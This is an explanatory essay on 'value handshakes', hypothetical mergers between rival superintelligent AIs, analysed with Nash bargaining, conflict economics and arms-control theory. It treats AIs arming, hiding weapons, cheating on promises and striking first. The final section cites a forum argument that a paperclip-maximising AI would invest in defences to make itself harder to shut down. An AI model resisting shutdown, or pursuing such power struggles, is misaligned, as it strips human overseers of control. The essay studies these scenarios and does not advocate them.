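# Disagreement points and the incentive to arm before a value handshake

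## What is a value handshake, and how does the disagreement point set its terms?

A value handshake is a proposed agreement by which rival artificial agents merge into one successor that pursues a weighted mix of their goals. Writers on the long-term future of AI propose it as an alternative to war between superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. The agents that could make such an agreement do not yet exist, but the same bargaining problem arises in treaties, lawsuits and company mergers. Both parties can gain by settling, but the terms depend on what each could get without a settlement. If the alternative is a fight, a party that prepares for it also improves its terms, so it may benefit from arming even when both sides fully expect to make peace.

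The usual illustration comes from Scott Alexander's essay *The Hour I First Believed*, which the online forum LessWrong quotes at length in its entry on the subject. Humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants to turn it into thumbtacks. When the two meet, each could try to conquer the other, but Alexander gives several reasons why they would rather not. The loser would be completely destroyed. Both sides would put resources into armies that could have gone into paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be so weakened that a third party could defeat it, and a superintelligence about to lose might have a scorched-earth option, such as triggering a vacuum collapse that destroys the universe. Two agents with superhuman powers of prediction could also work out beforehand who would win, so there would be little point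 in fighting.

The paperclip maker and the thumbtack maker could sign a peace treaty and take half the universe each, but Alexander thinks they would do better to merge. If both agree that the paperclip maker has a 60% chance of winning and the thumbtack maker 40%, both rewrite themselves as an agreed successor that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. The successor presents a united front to outsiders and can put each resource to its best use without trading. For example, suppose the universe holds 100 tons of iron and 100 tons of brass. A ton of iron makes two crates of paperclips or one of thumbtacks, and a ton of brass makes one crate of paperclips or two of thumbtacks. If each AI takes half of each metal and works alone, it makes 150 crates of its product. A merged agent that turns all the iron into paperclips and all the brass into thumbtacks makes 200 crates of each.

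The idea of merging predates Alexander's essay. In *trade or merge?*, a message to a mailing list about advanced AI, Dai (2008) compared two AIs with two corporations that want to cooperate. The corporations can avoid some of the haggling and contract enforcement that trade requires by merging, but they then take on agency costs, the losses that arise when the people who run an organisation do not quite share its owners' aims. Dai suggested that AIs could merge without agency costs. They would build a third AI to optimise a weighted average of their two utility functions, check its design during construction, and hand over everything they owned. Dai thought that any society of AIs might voluntarily become a single agent this way. A later post by Dai, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, concluded that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among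 themselves.

The two AIs hand their forces to a successor whose goal they have both checked, so that neither has anything left to attack with. If they instead replaced their war with a draw of lots at the same 60-40 odds but kept their armies, the paperclip maker could lose the draw and attack anyway. The thumbtack maker's overall chance of ending up in control would then fall from 40% to 16%. A value handshake requires a lot of the parties, above all that they have goals definite enough to write down and average, and that each can verify what the other has written.

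### The bargaining model

The game-theoretic definitions used here for such a negotiation follow Treutlein (2023), *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, which studies compromise between agents that cannot affect one another. A party's *utility* assigns a number to each outcome so that the party always prefers the option with the higher expected number. Only comparisons between the numbers matter, so multiplying them all by ten or adding five to each leaves the preferences unchanged. The *feasible set* contains every pair of utilities that the two parties could bring about. Its outer edge, the *Pareto frontier*, consists of the outcomes at which neither party can gain unless the other loses. The *disagreement point* is the pair of utilities that the parties are assumed to receive if they reach no agreement.

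The disagreement point can be peaceful. In one of Treutlein's examples, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and without a deal each spends everything on his or her own goal. Alice's utility rises in proportion to spending on her goal, while Bob's has diminishing returns in each place where somebody spends on his. Alice therefore gains by spending a little on Bob's goal at her end in return for Bob spending a larger amount on hers. Her utility rises from 10 to about 11.3, and his from about 3.2 to 3.8. Neither of them makes a threat, and a larger army would not have helped either one.

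A workable agreement has to give each party at least its disagreement payoff, or that party will not sign. It should also lie on the frontier, since otherwise both could do better. Usually a whole stretch of outcomes passes both tests, and the parties still have to choose one. The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the outcome that maximises the product of the two gains:

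(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the utilities under the agreement, and d₁ and d₂ are the utilities at the disagreement point. Measuring one party's utility in different units multiplies the product by the same factor everywhere, so the same outcome still maximizes it. Nash's rule is the only one that has this property, picks an outcome on the frontier, treats parties in identical positions identically, and gives the same answer when unchosen options are removed. There is also a case for it as a prediction. Treutlein notes that when two parties alternate offers and each round carries some risk that the talks collapse, their best play approaches the Nash outcome as that risk shrinks towards zero. Other rules divide the gains differently, but Nash's is the natural one to start with.

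### What ten points of odds are worth

Let the contested universe be a resource of size 1, and let each AI's utility equal its share. A war would destroy a fifth of the resource, and the winner would take the remaining 0.8. If the odds are 60-40 in the paperclip maker's favor, it expects 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 from war and the thumbtack maker expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, so the disagreement point is (0.48, 0.32).

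Peace saves the 0.2 that war would destroy, and the two bargain over that saving. If the paperclip maker receives a share x, its gain over war is x − 0.48. The thumbtack maker receives 1 − x, so its gain is 1 − x − 0.32, or 0.68 − x. The product of these gains, (x − 0.48)(0.68 − x), is largest halfway between 0.48 and 0.68, so the Nash shares are 0.58 and 0.42, and each side gains 0.10 over war. Alexander's 60-40 split would also beat war for both, with gains of 0.12 and 0.08, but it gives the stronger side more of the saving.

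Now let the paperclip maker build enough weapons before the talks to raise its odds to 70%. The disagreement point moves to (0.56, 0.24), and the midpoint rule gives shares of 0.66 and 0.34. In general, if p is a party's chance of winning and δ is the fraction of the resource that war destroys, that party's Nash share is

(1 − δ)p + δ/2

The value of p depends on both sides' arms through a formula that economists call a contest function. At δ = 0.2, each extra percentage point in a party's chance of winning adds 0.8 of a percentage point to its share of the universe. The odds matter less when war is more destructive, because the parties split a larger saving equally. At δ = 0.5, the same rise from 60% to 70% adds only 5 percentage points to the paperclip maker's share.

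Raising its chance of winning by ten percentage points therefore gets the paperclip maker another 0.08 of everything there is, without a battle. Any weapons that take less than that to build are worth building. The thumbtack maker can make the same calculation. If both arm and their efforts cancel out, the odds return to 60-40 and the shares to what they were, but both have used resources on weapons.

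The merger Alexander describes would still give both AIs a reason to arm beforehand, because it mixes their values "in proportion to their strength (or chance of military victory, or whatever)". This undercuts one of his reasons for merging, which is that it would spare them the waste of a military build-up. How strong is the incentive to arm, and how much would the two sides waste on it? Would strength still affect the terms under a different disagreement point, another rule for sharing the gains, or a policy of refusing to give in to threats, or if the AIs merged before anyone knew who was stronger?

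For simplicity, the example assumes that both AIs agree on the odds, as they do in Alexander's story. If each instead put its own chance of victory at 70%, each would expect 0.56 from war, and no division of a resource of size 1 could give both that much.

### Weights and shares

Alexander goes directly from 60-40 odds to a 60-40 mix, but the numbers in the mix could be either shares or weights. A *share* is a portion of the resource, while a *weight* is the number by which the merged agent multiplies one party's utility before adding the two utilities together. Shares and weights coincide only in special cases.

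Suppose that each AI's utility is the square root of the resources that go to its goal, so that the first star's worth of paperclips matters more than the thousandth. A merged agent with weights of 0.6 for the paperclip maker and 0.4 for the thumbtack maker chooses x, the paperclip maker's share of the resources, to maximise 0.6√x + 0.4√(1 − x). At the maximum, a little more resource would add the same amount to either term, which happens when √x is 1.5 times √(1 − x). The resources therefore split 2.25 to 1, with about 69% going to the paperclip maker's goal and 31% to the thumbtack maker's. Parties that wanted a 60-40 split of the resources would need weights of about 0.55 and 0.45. With logarithmic utility, where returns diminish faster, the weights equal the shares.

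With linear utility, the merged agent maximises 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x), where x is the paperclip maker's share. This keeps rising until x reaches 1, so the paperclip maker gets the entire universe. It would still get everything at weights of 0.51 and 0.49, while at exactly equal weights the merged agent would be indifferent between all divisions. Linear parties therefore need something besides weights to divide the universe. They can write the shares into the deal as a constraint on the successor, or they can build the successor to draw lots once, at the start, and then serve only the winner. A linear agent values a 58% chance of the whole universe as much as a certain 58% of it. The draw has to happen inside the handover, because the loser would otherwise have a strong incentive to go back on the deal.

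The shape of the frontier explains both results. On a graph with one party's utility on each axis, the frontier in the square-root case is a quarter circle, because the squares of the two utilities always add up to 1. Maximising a weighted sum means sliding a straight line outwards until it only just touches the frontier, with the ratio of the weights setting the line's slope. On a smooth curve that bulges outwards, slopes and points match one to one, so the parties can bargain over outcomes, settle on one, and read off the weights that will make their successor choose it. Where the frontier is flat, as with linear utility, the line either lies along the whole stretch or touches only at an end. Where the frontier has a corner, as Treutlein points out, a range of weights leads to the same outcome. The universe of iron and brass has such a corner. If the AIs count utility in crates, any weight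 between one third and two thirds for the paperclip maker sends all the iron to paperclips and all the brass to thumbtacks. Above two thirds, the paperclip maker gets all the brass as well.

The table shows how the terms of the merger depend on each side's odds of winning a war in the running example, with war still destroying a fifth of the resource. The paperclip maker's figure comes first in each pair. In the last row, the paperclip maker is certain to win.

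| Odds in war | Nash shares, linear utility | Nash shares, square-root utility | Weights that produce the square-root shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-40 | 0.58, 0.42 | 0.59, 0.41 | 0.55, 0.45 |
| 70-30 | 0.66, 0.34 | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.59, 0.41 |
| 100-0 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.93, 0.07 | 0.79, 0.21 |

In the square-root case, a rise in the odds from 60% to 70% moves the paperclip maker's weight by only about four points but raises its share of the universe by nine. Someone who looked only at the weights would therefore underestimate how much it gained by arming.

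The weights also mean nothing until the units of utility are fixed. If thumbtacks are counted by the thousand instead of singly, the thumbtack maker's weight must grow a thousandfold to have the same effect. Treutlein argues against solving this by putting both utility functions on a standard scale and adding them with equal weights. In a small example, two players each get 0 if they make no deal. Scaling both utility functions by their variance, the spread of their values over all outcomes, picks a compromise that gives one player 3 and the other −1, so the second player would refuse to join. A standard scale takes no account of the disagreement point, so Treutlein prefers to choose an outcome first and derive the weights from it.

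The link between weights and efficient outcomes also holds for a machine that acts and learns over time. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considered two parties, perhaps rival nations, who build one machine to act for both and who might otherwise race to build competing ones. He proved that a policy for the machine is Pareto optimal exactly when some pair of weights makes it the best policy for the weighted sum, provided that the machine can make a random choice at the outset. If the parties' beliefs differ, fixed weights on their utility functions are generally not enough. The machine must judge each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. Starting from the negotiated weights, it must also give more priority over time to whichever party's beliefs better predicted its later observations, so the parties in effect bet some of their influence on their forecasts.

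None of these theorems determines which weights the parties should start from. In a forum discussion of bargaining rules, one commenter asked where the ratios in a value handshake are supposed to come from and was dissatisfied with the usual answer, the odds of winning a war. That answer seemed to the commenter neither principled nor likely to lead to good outcomes, since a small difference in power can produce a large difference in the odds, and superintelligences would presumably want to make their forecasts more accurate.

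Accurate forecasts are a problem for Alexander's story. If both AIs can foresee who would win, the odds are close to 100-0, whereas a 60-40 mix implies that they are still unsure. A certain loser gets nothing under Alexander's rule of mixing by the odds, but under Nash's rule it gets 0.10 in the linear case, which is half of what the war would have destroyed. The winner concedes that share only to avoid the damage, so a loser able to make the war destroy three fifths of the resource, instead of one fifth, would get 0.30.

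## How much do rivals arm when each one's share follows its strength?

The running example didn't state what it cost the paperclip maker to raise its odds from 60% to 70%. How far the two AIs would go depends on what arms cost and how much they move the odds. Economists who study conflict combine both in a "guns and butter" model, named for the choice between making weapons and making things to consume. The economist Trygve Haavelmo set out an early version in 1954, but *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006) says it had no discernible influence. Jack Hirshleifer began the modern version in the late 1980s, and Stergios Skaperdas and others then developed it.

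### Guns and butter

Two parties each start with resources R. Each spends part of them, G, on arms, and what remains goes into a common pool of 2R − G₁ − G₂, all of which is contested. This fits a value handshake fairly well, since in Dai's version both AIs hand over everything they own to the successor. The arms produce nothing. They only affect the first party's chance of winning, p, through the contest function:

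p = G₁^m / (G₁^m + G₂^m)

The exponent m measures how decisive the contest is. A party with twice its rival's arms wins two times in three at m = 1 and four times in five at m = 2.

Suppose first that each party's share of the pool equals its chance of winning, as in Alexander's 60-40 merger. The first party then receives p × (2R − G₁ − G₂). One more unit of arms raises p but takes a unit out of the pool, and the party keeps buying arms until the gain no longer exceeds the loss. When both sides hold the same arms G, an extra unit raises p by about m/4G. The pool is 2(R − G), so the gain is m(R − G)/2G. The loss is only half a unit, because the rival would have received the other half. Setting the two equal gives

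m(R − G)/2G = 1/2, and so G = mR/(1 + m)

At m = 1 each party spends half of what it has on arms, and at m = 2 it spends two thirds. If each starts with 100 units and m = 1, each spends 50 and ends up with 50. If neither had armed, each would have had 100. The odds are 50-50 in both cases, since the two arsenals are equal.

If both sides were unarmed, a single gun would win the whole pool under this contest function, so each would want to buy one. *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) uses this argument to prove that both sides staying unarmed can never be an equilibrium when only the ratio of arms matters. Both would benefit from an enforceable promise to stay unarmed, but the model assumes they cannot make one.

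### What the handshake saves

If the parties expect to fight, and war destroys a fraction δ of the pool, the first party's expected payoff is (1 − δ) × p × (2R − G₁ − G₂). The factor 1 − δ reduces the gain and the loss from another weapon in the same proportion, so the best G doesn't change. Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude that a risk-neutral party, one that cares only about the average amount it receives, arms just as much for a settlement that gives it a share equal to its odds of winning as it does for a war.

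If each party starts with 100 units, m = 1, and war destroys a fifth of the pool, each expects 40 from war and gets 50 from the handshake. If neither had armed, each would have had 100. The handshake recovers 10 of the 60 units that each would lose by arming and fighting, but each has already spent the other 50 on weapons.

The Nash rule does better. Arms affect only the first term of the Nash share, (1 − δ)p + δ/2, so another weapon now brings in 1 − δ times as much as before, while its cost is still half a unit. The equilibrium becomes

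G = (1 − δ)mR / (1 + (1 − δ)m)

At m = 1 and δ = 0.5, each side spends a third of R on arms and ends up with two thirds. Under the Nash rule, the sides arm less when the war they avoid would have been more destructive, because more is divided equally and less by strength. Both are therefore better off. In an actual war, destruction doesn't affect arming, because it reduces both the value of winning and the value of the pool that each weapon uses up.

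That holds only if neither side controls δ. A side that can deliberately raise the damage may use that as a threat, and how much a war destroys may depend on the weapons used. In *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, Chang and Luo (2017) let destruction depend on the fighting. They found cases in which spending on arms plus war damage came to less than the spending on arms needed to guard a settlement, so both sides preferred to fight.

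Peace may also create value that war would not, as when the merged AI puts all the iron into paperclips and all the brass into thumbtacks. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2017) models two countries that can trade if they settle but not if they fight. By its formula for m = 1, if trade doubles the value of an equally divided pool, splitting the surplus leads each side to spend a third of its resources on arms, compared with half in war. Staying unarmed is then also an equilibrium. *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) found that when the parties are alike, bargaining rules less sensitive to the war payoffs lead to less arming.

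### Decisiveness

One way to derive the contest function is to multiply each side's arms by a random factor and give victory to the side with the larger result. Garfinkel and Skaperdas credit this derivation to Jia. In it, a higher m means chance matters less. At m = 1, a 10% lead in arms gives a 52% chance of winning. At m = 10, the same lead gives 72%, because 1.1 to the tenth power is about 2.6, and 2.6 out of 3.6 is 72%. As m grows without limit, the function approaches the combat equations that Lanchester published in 1916, in which the larger force always wins.

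The table shows the fraction of its resources that each side spends on arms at different levels of decisiveness. All the numbers come from the formulas above, not from measurements.

| Decisiveness (m) | Odds with a 10% lead in arms | Arms, if shares equal the odds | Arms under the Nash rule, war destroys 20% | Arms under the Nash rule, war destroys 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51% | 33% | 29% | 20% |
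| 1 | 52% | 50% | 44% | 33% |
| 2 | 55% | 67% | 62% | 50% |
| 10 | 72% | 91% | 89% | no steady level |

The last cell has no number because the formula for the Nash rule fails once m exceeds 2/δ. With 100 units each, m = 10 and δ = 0.5, the formula implies that each side spends 83 on arms and receives about 17. But a side that disarmed completely would still get a quarter of the pool, because the Nash rule gives it half of what war would destroy. The pool would then be about 117, so the disarmed side would receive about 29. Its rival could then cut its own arms to almost nothing and still be sure of winning, but that would make the first side want to rearm. No pair of fixed arms budgets is stable, so each side would have to choose its level partly at random. This problem does not arise when shares equal the odds, because a side without arms then gets nothing.

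High decisiveness may be the relevant case for superintelligences. If two AIs can accurately predict the winner of a war just by comparing their forces, chance plays little part and m is large. Alexander's rule would have them put nearly everything into arms. But they might also predict the winner from something neither can change, such as who holds the better position, and then the incentive to arm could be much weaker. The historical record provides no figure for m, and when Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote their survey, they knew of no empirical estimates of contest functions.

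High decisiveness can also end the armed standoff in which the parties bargain. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995) concludes that rivals can coexist without a higher authority only if decisiveness is low enough and incomes stay above the minimum needed to survive. Each party in the example keeps 9 of its 100 units under the odds rule at m = 10.

### Ratios and differences

In the contest function above, two tanks against one give the same odds as two thousand against one thousand. Hirshleifer objected that this rules out unarmed peace by construction, although countries do sometimes live in peace, or surrender without losing everything. He proposed a function in which the odds depend on the difference between the two sides' arms:

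p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(G₂ − G₁)))

Here k plays the same role as m, and an unarmed party keeps some chance of success. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, two sides compete for a prize worth 100 to each, with k = 0.04. The first unit of arms would raise a side's chance of winning by one percentage point, which is worth only what the unit costs, so both can stay unarmed. If one side values the prize at 400, it spends about 66 on arms, while the other spends nothing and keeps 7% of the prize.

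Accounts of military practice give the difference form some support. As Ewerhart summarises them, extra troops bring rising returns while a side is outnumbered and falling returns once it has the larger force. In the ratio form, rising returns end before the two sides are equal, if they occur at all. At m = 3, they end when a side's chance of winning reaches one in three. Hirshleifer cites a study of Allied and German forces in the Second World War by the military historian T. N. Dupuy, in which the curves generally change from rising to falling returns near equal strength.

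Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form to fit wars with refuges, poor information and tired victors. It is hard to say which kind of war superintelligences would fight. They might have excellent information about each other, but a loser might also find plenty of refuges in a galaxy.

The difference form does not reliably lead to less waste, either. In the guns-and-butter model, with shares equal to the odds, it gives no arming as long as R is below 1/k, and G = R − 1/k above that. With k = 0.01, two parties with 100 units each stay unarmed. If they have 1,000 each, both spend 900 on arms and keep 100, so all of their extra wealth goes into weapons. This calculation uses Hirshleifer's function and assumes that k stays the same as the parties grow. Under the ratio form, the wasted fraction is the same however rich the rivals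 are.

### Unequal rivals, risk and reusable weapons

The basic result holds even when starting resources are quite unequal. If one party has 130 units and the other 70, each still spends 50 on arms at m = 1 and gets half of what is left, because both compete for the same pool and give up the same amount for each weapon. Hirshleifer called this tendency the paradox of power. It weakens when the poorer side runs out of resources. A party with 20 units facing one with 180 spends all 20 on arms, while its rival spends about 43. The poorer party still gets 32% of the pool, though it started with 10% of the resources.

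Being better at production makes a party weaker. If one AI can make four times as much as the other from each unit of resources, it gives up four times as much output for each weapon, so it arms less. At m = 1 its chance of winning is only one in three. *Cooperation, Conflict and Power in the Absence of Property Rights* (1992) likewise found that, other things being equal, the party with the more valuable productive resources has less power. Power-weighted merging would then favour whichever AI would lose the least output by switching from production to weapons.

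Inequality in fighting ability can prevent a deal. In *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-front Investments* (Schaller and Skaperdas, 2019), each side invests before it knows the terms and incurs further costs only if it fights. Total investment falls as the gap in strength widens. But the stronger side's chance of winning a fight is larger than its Nash share, and it may need to invest less when it plans to fight than when it plans to bargain. If the gap is wide enough and the early investments matter enough, the stronger side prefers to commit to conflict from the start.

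The assumption of risk neutrality matters more. Suppose instead that each party's utility is the square root of what it receives. At m = 1, each side would then spend two thirds of its resources preparing for war, because a somewhat smaller pool matters little to the winner, while the loser gets nothing. Each would spend only half if it expected a handshake that divided the resources by the odds. But if the odds set the weights in the merged agent's goal, each side would again spend two thirds, because with square-root utility a small lead in weight becomes a larger lead in resources. The exact match with war is specific to the square root, but the calculation shows that parties who want less arming should use the odds to set shares of the resources rather than weights.

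Spending also depends on whether the prize is fixed. The guns-and-butter pool shrinks as the parties arm. In the older rent-seeking models, built to study lobbying, the prize is fixed and each side bears the full expense of its own effort. For a fixed prize of 2R, each side spends mR/2. This matches the guns-and-butter result at m = 1, but at m = 0.5 it is a quarter of R, compared with a third in guns and butter. *A comparison of rent-seeking models and economic models of conflict* (1997) also found that the conflict model tends to involve relatively more spending on the struggle over wealth.

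For AIs at the start of their expansion, a fixed prize may be the better description. Suppose each holds 100 units now and they are bargaining over a future worth a million. At m = 1, the fixed-prize formula gives spending of 250,000 each, which is more than they have, so both would spend everything. They would waste all of their present resources, but only 0.02% of the prize. The waste would be larger if they needed those resources to reach the prize, or if they lost part of it through the delay.

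Many of an AI's weapons, such as its computers and factories, might be useful to the successor, although the model assumes that arms are pure waste. But if part of their value is recoverable, each side also buys more of them, which offsets some or all of the saving. At m = 1, with shares equal to the odds, if a quarter of the value of arms is recoverable after the merger, each side puts 67 units into arms instead of 50 and still loses 50. If half is recoverable, each side puts in all 100 units and still loses 50. The loss falls only when more than half is recoverable, because each side then has nothing left to buy more arms with.

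Parties arm more when there are more than two of them. With ten equal parties at m = 1, the same calculation has each spend 90% of its resources on weapons, because each now bears only a tenth of what its weapons take from the pool. Hausken points out in *Production and conflict models versus rent-seeking models* that a newcomer to such a contest at least adds something to the pool, whereas a newcomer to a fixed-prize contest is only another claimant.

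The model also assumes that the parties arm and settle only once. In a two-period version by Garfinkel and Skaperdas, the winner of an early war eliminates its rival and never has to arm again, while parties that settle must arm for the next round of talks. If the two periods count equally and m = 1, both sides prefer war to a settlement whenever war would destroy less than a fifth of the resources. A permanent merger would remove this motive for war because it also makes later arming unnecessary, but the parties would still arm before they merged.

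## If both sides foresee the waste, why do they not agree to stay unarmed?

Two AIs that can predict how much they would waste on weapons have an obvious reason to agree not to buy any. With 100 units each and m = 1, a reliable promise to stay unarmed would double what each ends up with, from 50 to 100. Political scientists have long studied the same puzzle about war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational states ever fight when both would do better to accept the likely result and avoid the losses from fighting.

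In Fearon's illustration, two parties are dividing $100, and a war would cost each $20 and give each an even chance of the whole sum. Any split that gives each more than $30 is better for both than war. Such splits exist whenever war is costly, the parties don't like gambling for its own sake, and the prize is divisible. Explaining a war therefore requires showing what stopped the parties from finding one of these deals or keeping to it, not just what each hoped to win.

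Fearon found two convincing explanations for war. The first is private information. Each side may know things about its own strength or resolve that the other doesn't, and may gain by bluffing or hiding them. The two may then disagree so much about the odds of winning that no split satisfies both. The second is a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a deal to war but one would later gain by breaking it. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so chance partly decides which disputes end in fighting.

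In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) extend Fearon's question about war to arming, asking why rivals arm when they could negotiate the outcome their arms would have produced and save the money. They consider this even more puzzling than war, because wars are rare while arming is everywhere. By their figures, the world spent about 2.2% of its output on armed forces in 2016.

### Why a bare promise fails

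Under the ratio contest function, a side with any arms is sure to beat a side with none. Garfinkel and Syropoulos give two unarmed sides even odds, so each AI in the example would receive 100 of the 200 units. If one secretly spent a single unit on arms, it would take 199. Each would have to forgo 99 units to keep a promise to stay unarmed, and each knows that the other faces the same temptation. Garfinkel and Syropoulos assume that no contract can limit arming and that nobody can undo arming once it is done. Under Hirshleifer's difference form, the first weapon brings much less, and an unarmed peace may need no promise.

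Parties that meet repeatedly can sometimes enforce the promise themselves. Suppose the two AIs divide a fresh pool of 200 units in every round, and that any cheating leads to an armed peace in which each gets 50 a round from then on. A cheater gains 99 once and loses 50 in every later round. Cheating brings no net gain if a unit in the next round is worth at least about two thirds of a unit now.

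A victim of cheating can retaliate only if it survives. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, although each would most like to shoot the other in the back. However much they value the future, neither can deter the other by promising to respond in kind, because the one who is shot can't shoot back. Rivals approaching a value handshake are in a similar position. If one cheats and then wins everything, or signs a permanent merger on better terms, the other has no later round in which to punish it.

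An AI with a long enough lead could strike before there was a rival to negotiate with. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a first AI that can permanently disable a second one. The attack succeeds if the first AI can prepare it in less time than the second AI's delay in arriving plus the time the second AI needs to prepare a defence.

### Inspection and its dangers

If the promise fails because the parties can hide their weapons, inspection looks like the remedy. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating can't by itself explain why arms control is so rare, since a state can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. In their model, one side may arm and the other may monitor it, and Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can arm. If the parties barely discount the future, the side that could arm will comply when

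[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λB − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one round, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the total that the deal saves the two sides, which is the most that anyone can offer for compliance. B is the advantage of being armed over being caught and punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the reward for complying times the chance that a cheater loses it. That chance includes the chance that the attempt succeeds, because the other side always notices a finished arsenal. For example, if an attempt costs 1, succeeds one time in ten and brings an advantage of 80 when it succeeds, and the deal saves 10, monitoring must catch at least two out of three unfinished attempts.

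Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspection reveals only whether a party is arming, some deal is always possible, however strong the temptation. With perfect inspection, cheating only leads to the contest that would have happened without a deal, so neither side risks anything by signing. The proof assumes that a party can arm only modestly before the other side can react. Under the ratio contest function, even modest arming is decisive against an unarmed rival, so inspectors would have to detect the first weapon.

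Small equal arsenals may therefore be easier to agree on than none. Coe and Vaynman argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons requires less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating from zero shifts the balance more. The running model gives the same result. If each AI openly keeps 10 units of arms, each ends up with 90. A cheater would do best by secretly raising its arms to about 35 units, which would leave it with 121. It would gain 31 by cheating, compared with 99 under a limit of zero, and would have to hide 25 units of new arms instead of one. The two AIs would waste 20 units between them, compared with 100 without a deal.

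In practice, an inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons also learns how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Monitoring must be thorough enough to deter cheating, but must not reveal so much that the monitoring side would rather exploit what it has learned than honour the deal. If inspections expose weaknesses faster than they expose cheating, no level of inspection meets both conditions. Iraq after the Gulf War is one of their cases. Its weapons programmes had stopped by 1996, but it obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that handled both weapons concealment and his personal security. The United States was then trying to have him overthrown, and took his resistance as a sign that he was hiding weapons. Coe and Vaynman find the same trade-off in negotiations between the world wars and during the Cold War.

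For AIs the trade-off could be severe. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons of similar power, because ships are large and look nothing like civilian goods. An AI's arms might consist of code, plans and spare computing power. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses to some degree. An inspector might have to read everything on a computer cluster, including the AI's plans for its own defence, to be sure that the AI was using it to plan paperclip production and not an attack. Better instruments don't necessarily help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can improve the monitoring of arms agreements, but that the same information can give the monitoring side a military advantage.

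An inspector that reports only "complying" or "not complying" would avoid the trade-off. Coe and Vaynman consider giving the job to a third party, but both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and immune to infiltration. The United States reportedly did infiltrate the United Nations inspectors in Iraq. AIs might do better than states. Dai's version of the merger requires two AIs to build a third together and check its design, and if they can do that, they could presumably build a narrow inspector the same way. They would still have to let it in before the merger, when a leak could harm either of them.

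### When armed peace costs more than war

Rivals who can't limit their arms may still avoid war, but they must then pay for weapons in every round. Coe and Vaynman identify two separate motives for attacking a rival that is arming: to prevent a shift in the balance of power, and to escape the cost of the arms. They credit Robert Powell's 1993 work with showing that these costs and shifts can lead to arming, or to a war to prevent it.

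In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's two-period model, the prospect of having to arm again makes war the better choice if it would destroy less than a fifth of the resources. Over many rounds the limit is higher. If two AIs each receive 100 units a round and keep 50 after arming, a war that permanently destroyed 40% of all resources would give each an even chance of 120 units a round, worth 60 on average. By this rough calculation, war is better whenever it would destroy less than half of all resources, provided the rivals care enough about later rounds. Garfinkel and Syropoulos find that war never happens in their model as long as trade has some value, but that model has only one round, so winning can't spare anyone from arming later.

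A shift in power can cause a war even if neither side has secrets. Suppose the thumbtack maker has an even chance of winning a war today but only a 20% chance from the next round on, and war still destroys a fifth of the resource. There are ten rounds, each with a resource of size 1. War now is worth 0.4 a round to the thumbtack maker, or 4 in total. If it stays at peace, it can get at most the whole resource in the first round and then 0.26 a round under the Nash rule, for a total of about 3.3. The paperclip maker would like to promise better terms later, but once it is stronger it has no reason to keep the promise. In Fearon's account, a declining state starts such a war because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, not because it fears an attack.

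An irreversible merger would remove this motive for war as well. If the two AIs merge today at equal shares, the thumbtack maker gets half of every later round, for a total of 5, and the paperclip maker no longer has an army it could use to force a renegotiation. A merger is the binding commitment that Fearon's states lack, but it binds the AIs only once they have signed, so they may still arm beforehand.

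### Merging on the predicted result of the race

The AIs might also avoid this waste by merging before either had built anything. In an online discussion of AI mergers, one participant doubted it. If people would spend more resources on paperclips when the paperclip maker was hard to shut down, the participant argued, it would invest in defences or weapons to make itself harder to shut down, and an arms race would follow. Another participant replied that the paperclip maker wouldn't need to invest anything, because the two sides would predict how the race and any war would go, account for all the losses in their bargaining, and merge at once on the predicted terms.

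This reply extends Fearon's logic to the earlier decision whether to arm. If two equal AIs both foresee that a race would leave them with 50 units each, they can merge immediately and keep 100 each. When both know everything relevant and the merger takes no time, neither has a reason to race first.

However, the AIs have to agree on the prediction. Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, holds that rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same odds. Superintelligences might make few reasoning errors, but they could still have secrets, and some secrets lose their value when shared. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. The Russians would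 have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its army, and revealing Japan's plan of attack could have ruined it.

The participants in the discussion ran into the same difficulty. The one who expected an immediate merger suggested that an AI could commit in advance to giving its rival a larger share if a check confirmed the rival's secret advantage. Others objected that merely mentioning an advantage reveals information, and that the advantage might be a method of cheating on commitments. An AI might also have to reveal its code, and with it its secrets, to prove that its commitment was binding. Both sides would then need a neutral arbiter in control of all their resources, which is close to needing a merger before the bargaining can start. A weaker party could also prolong the talks while it armed.

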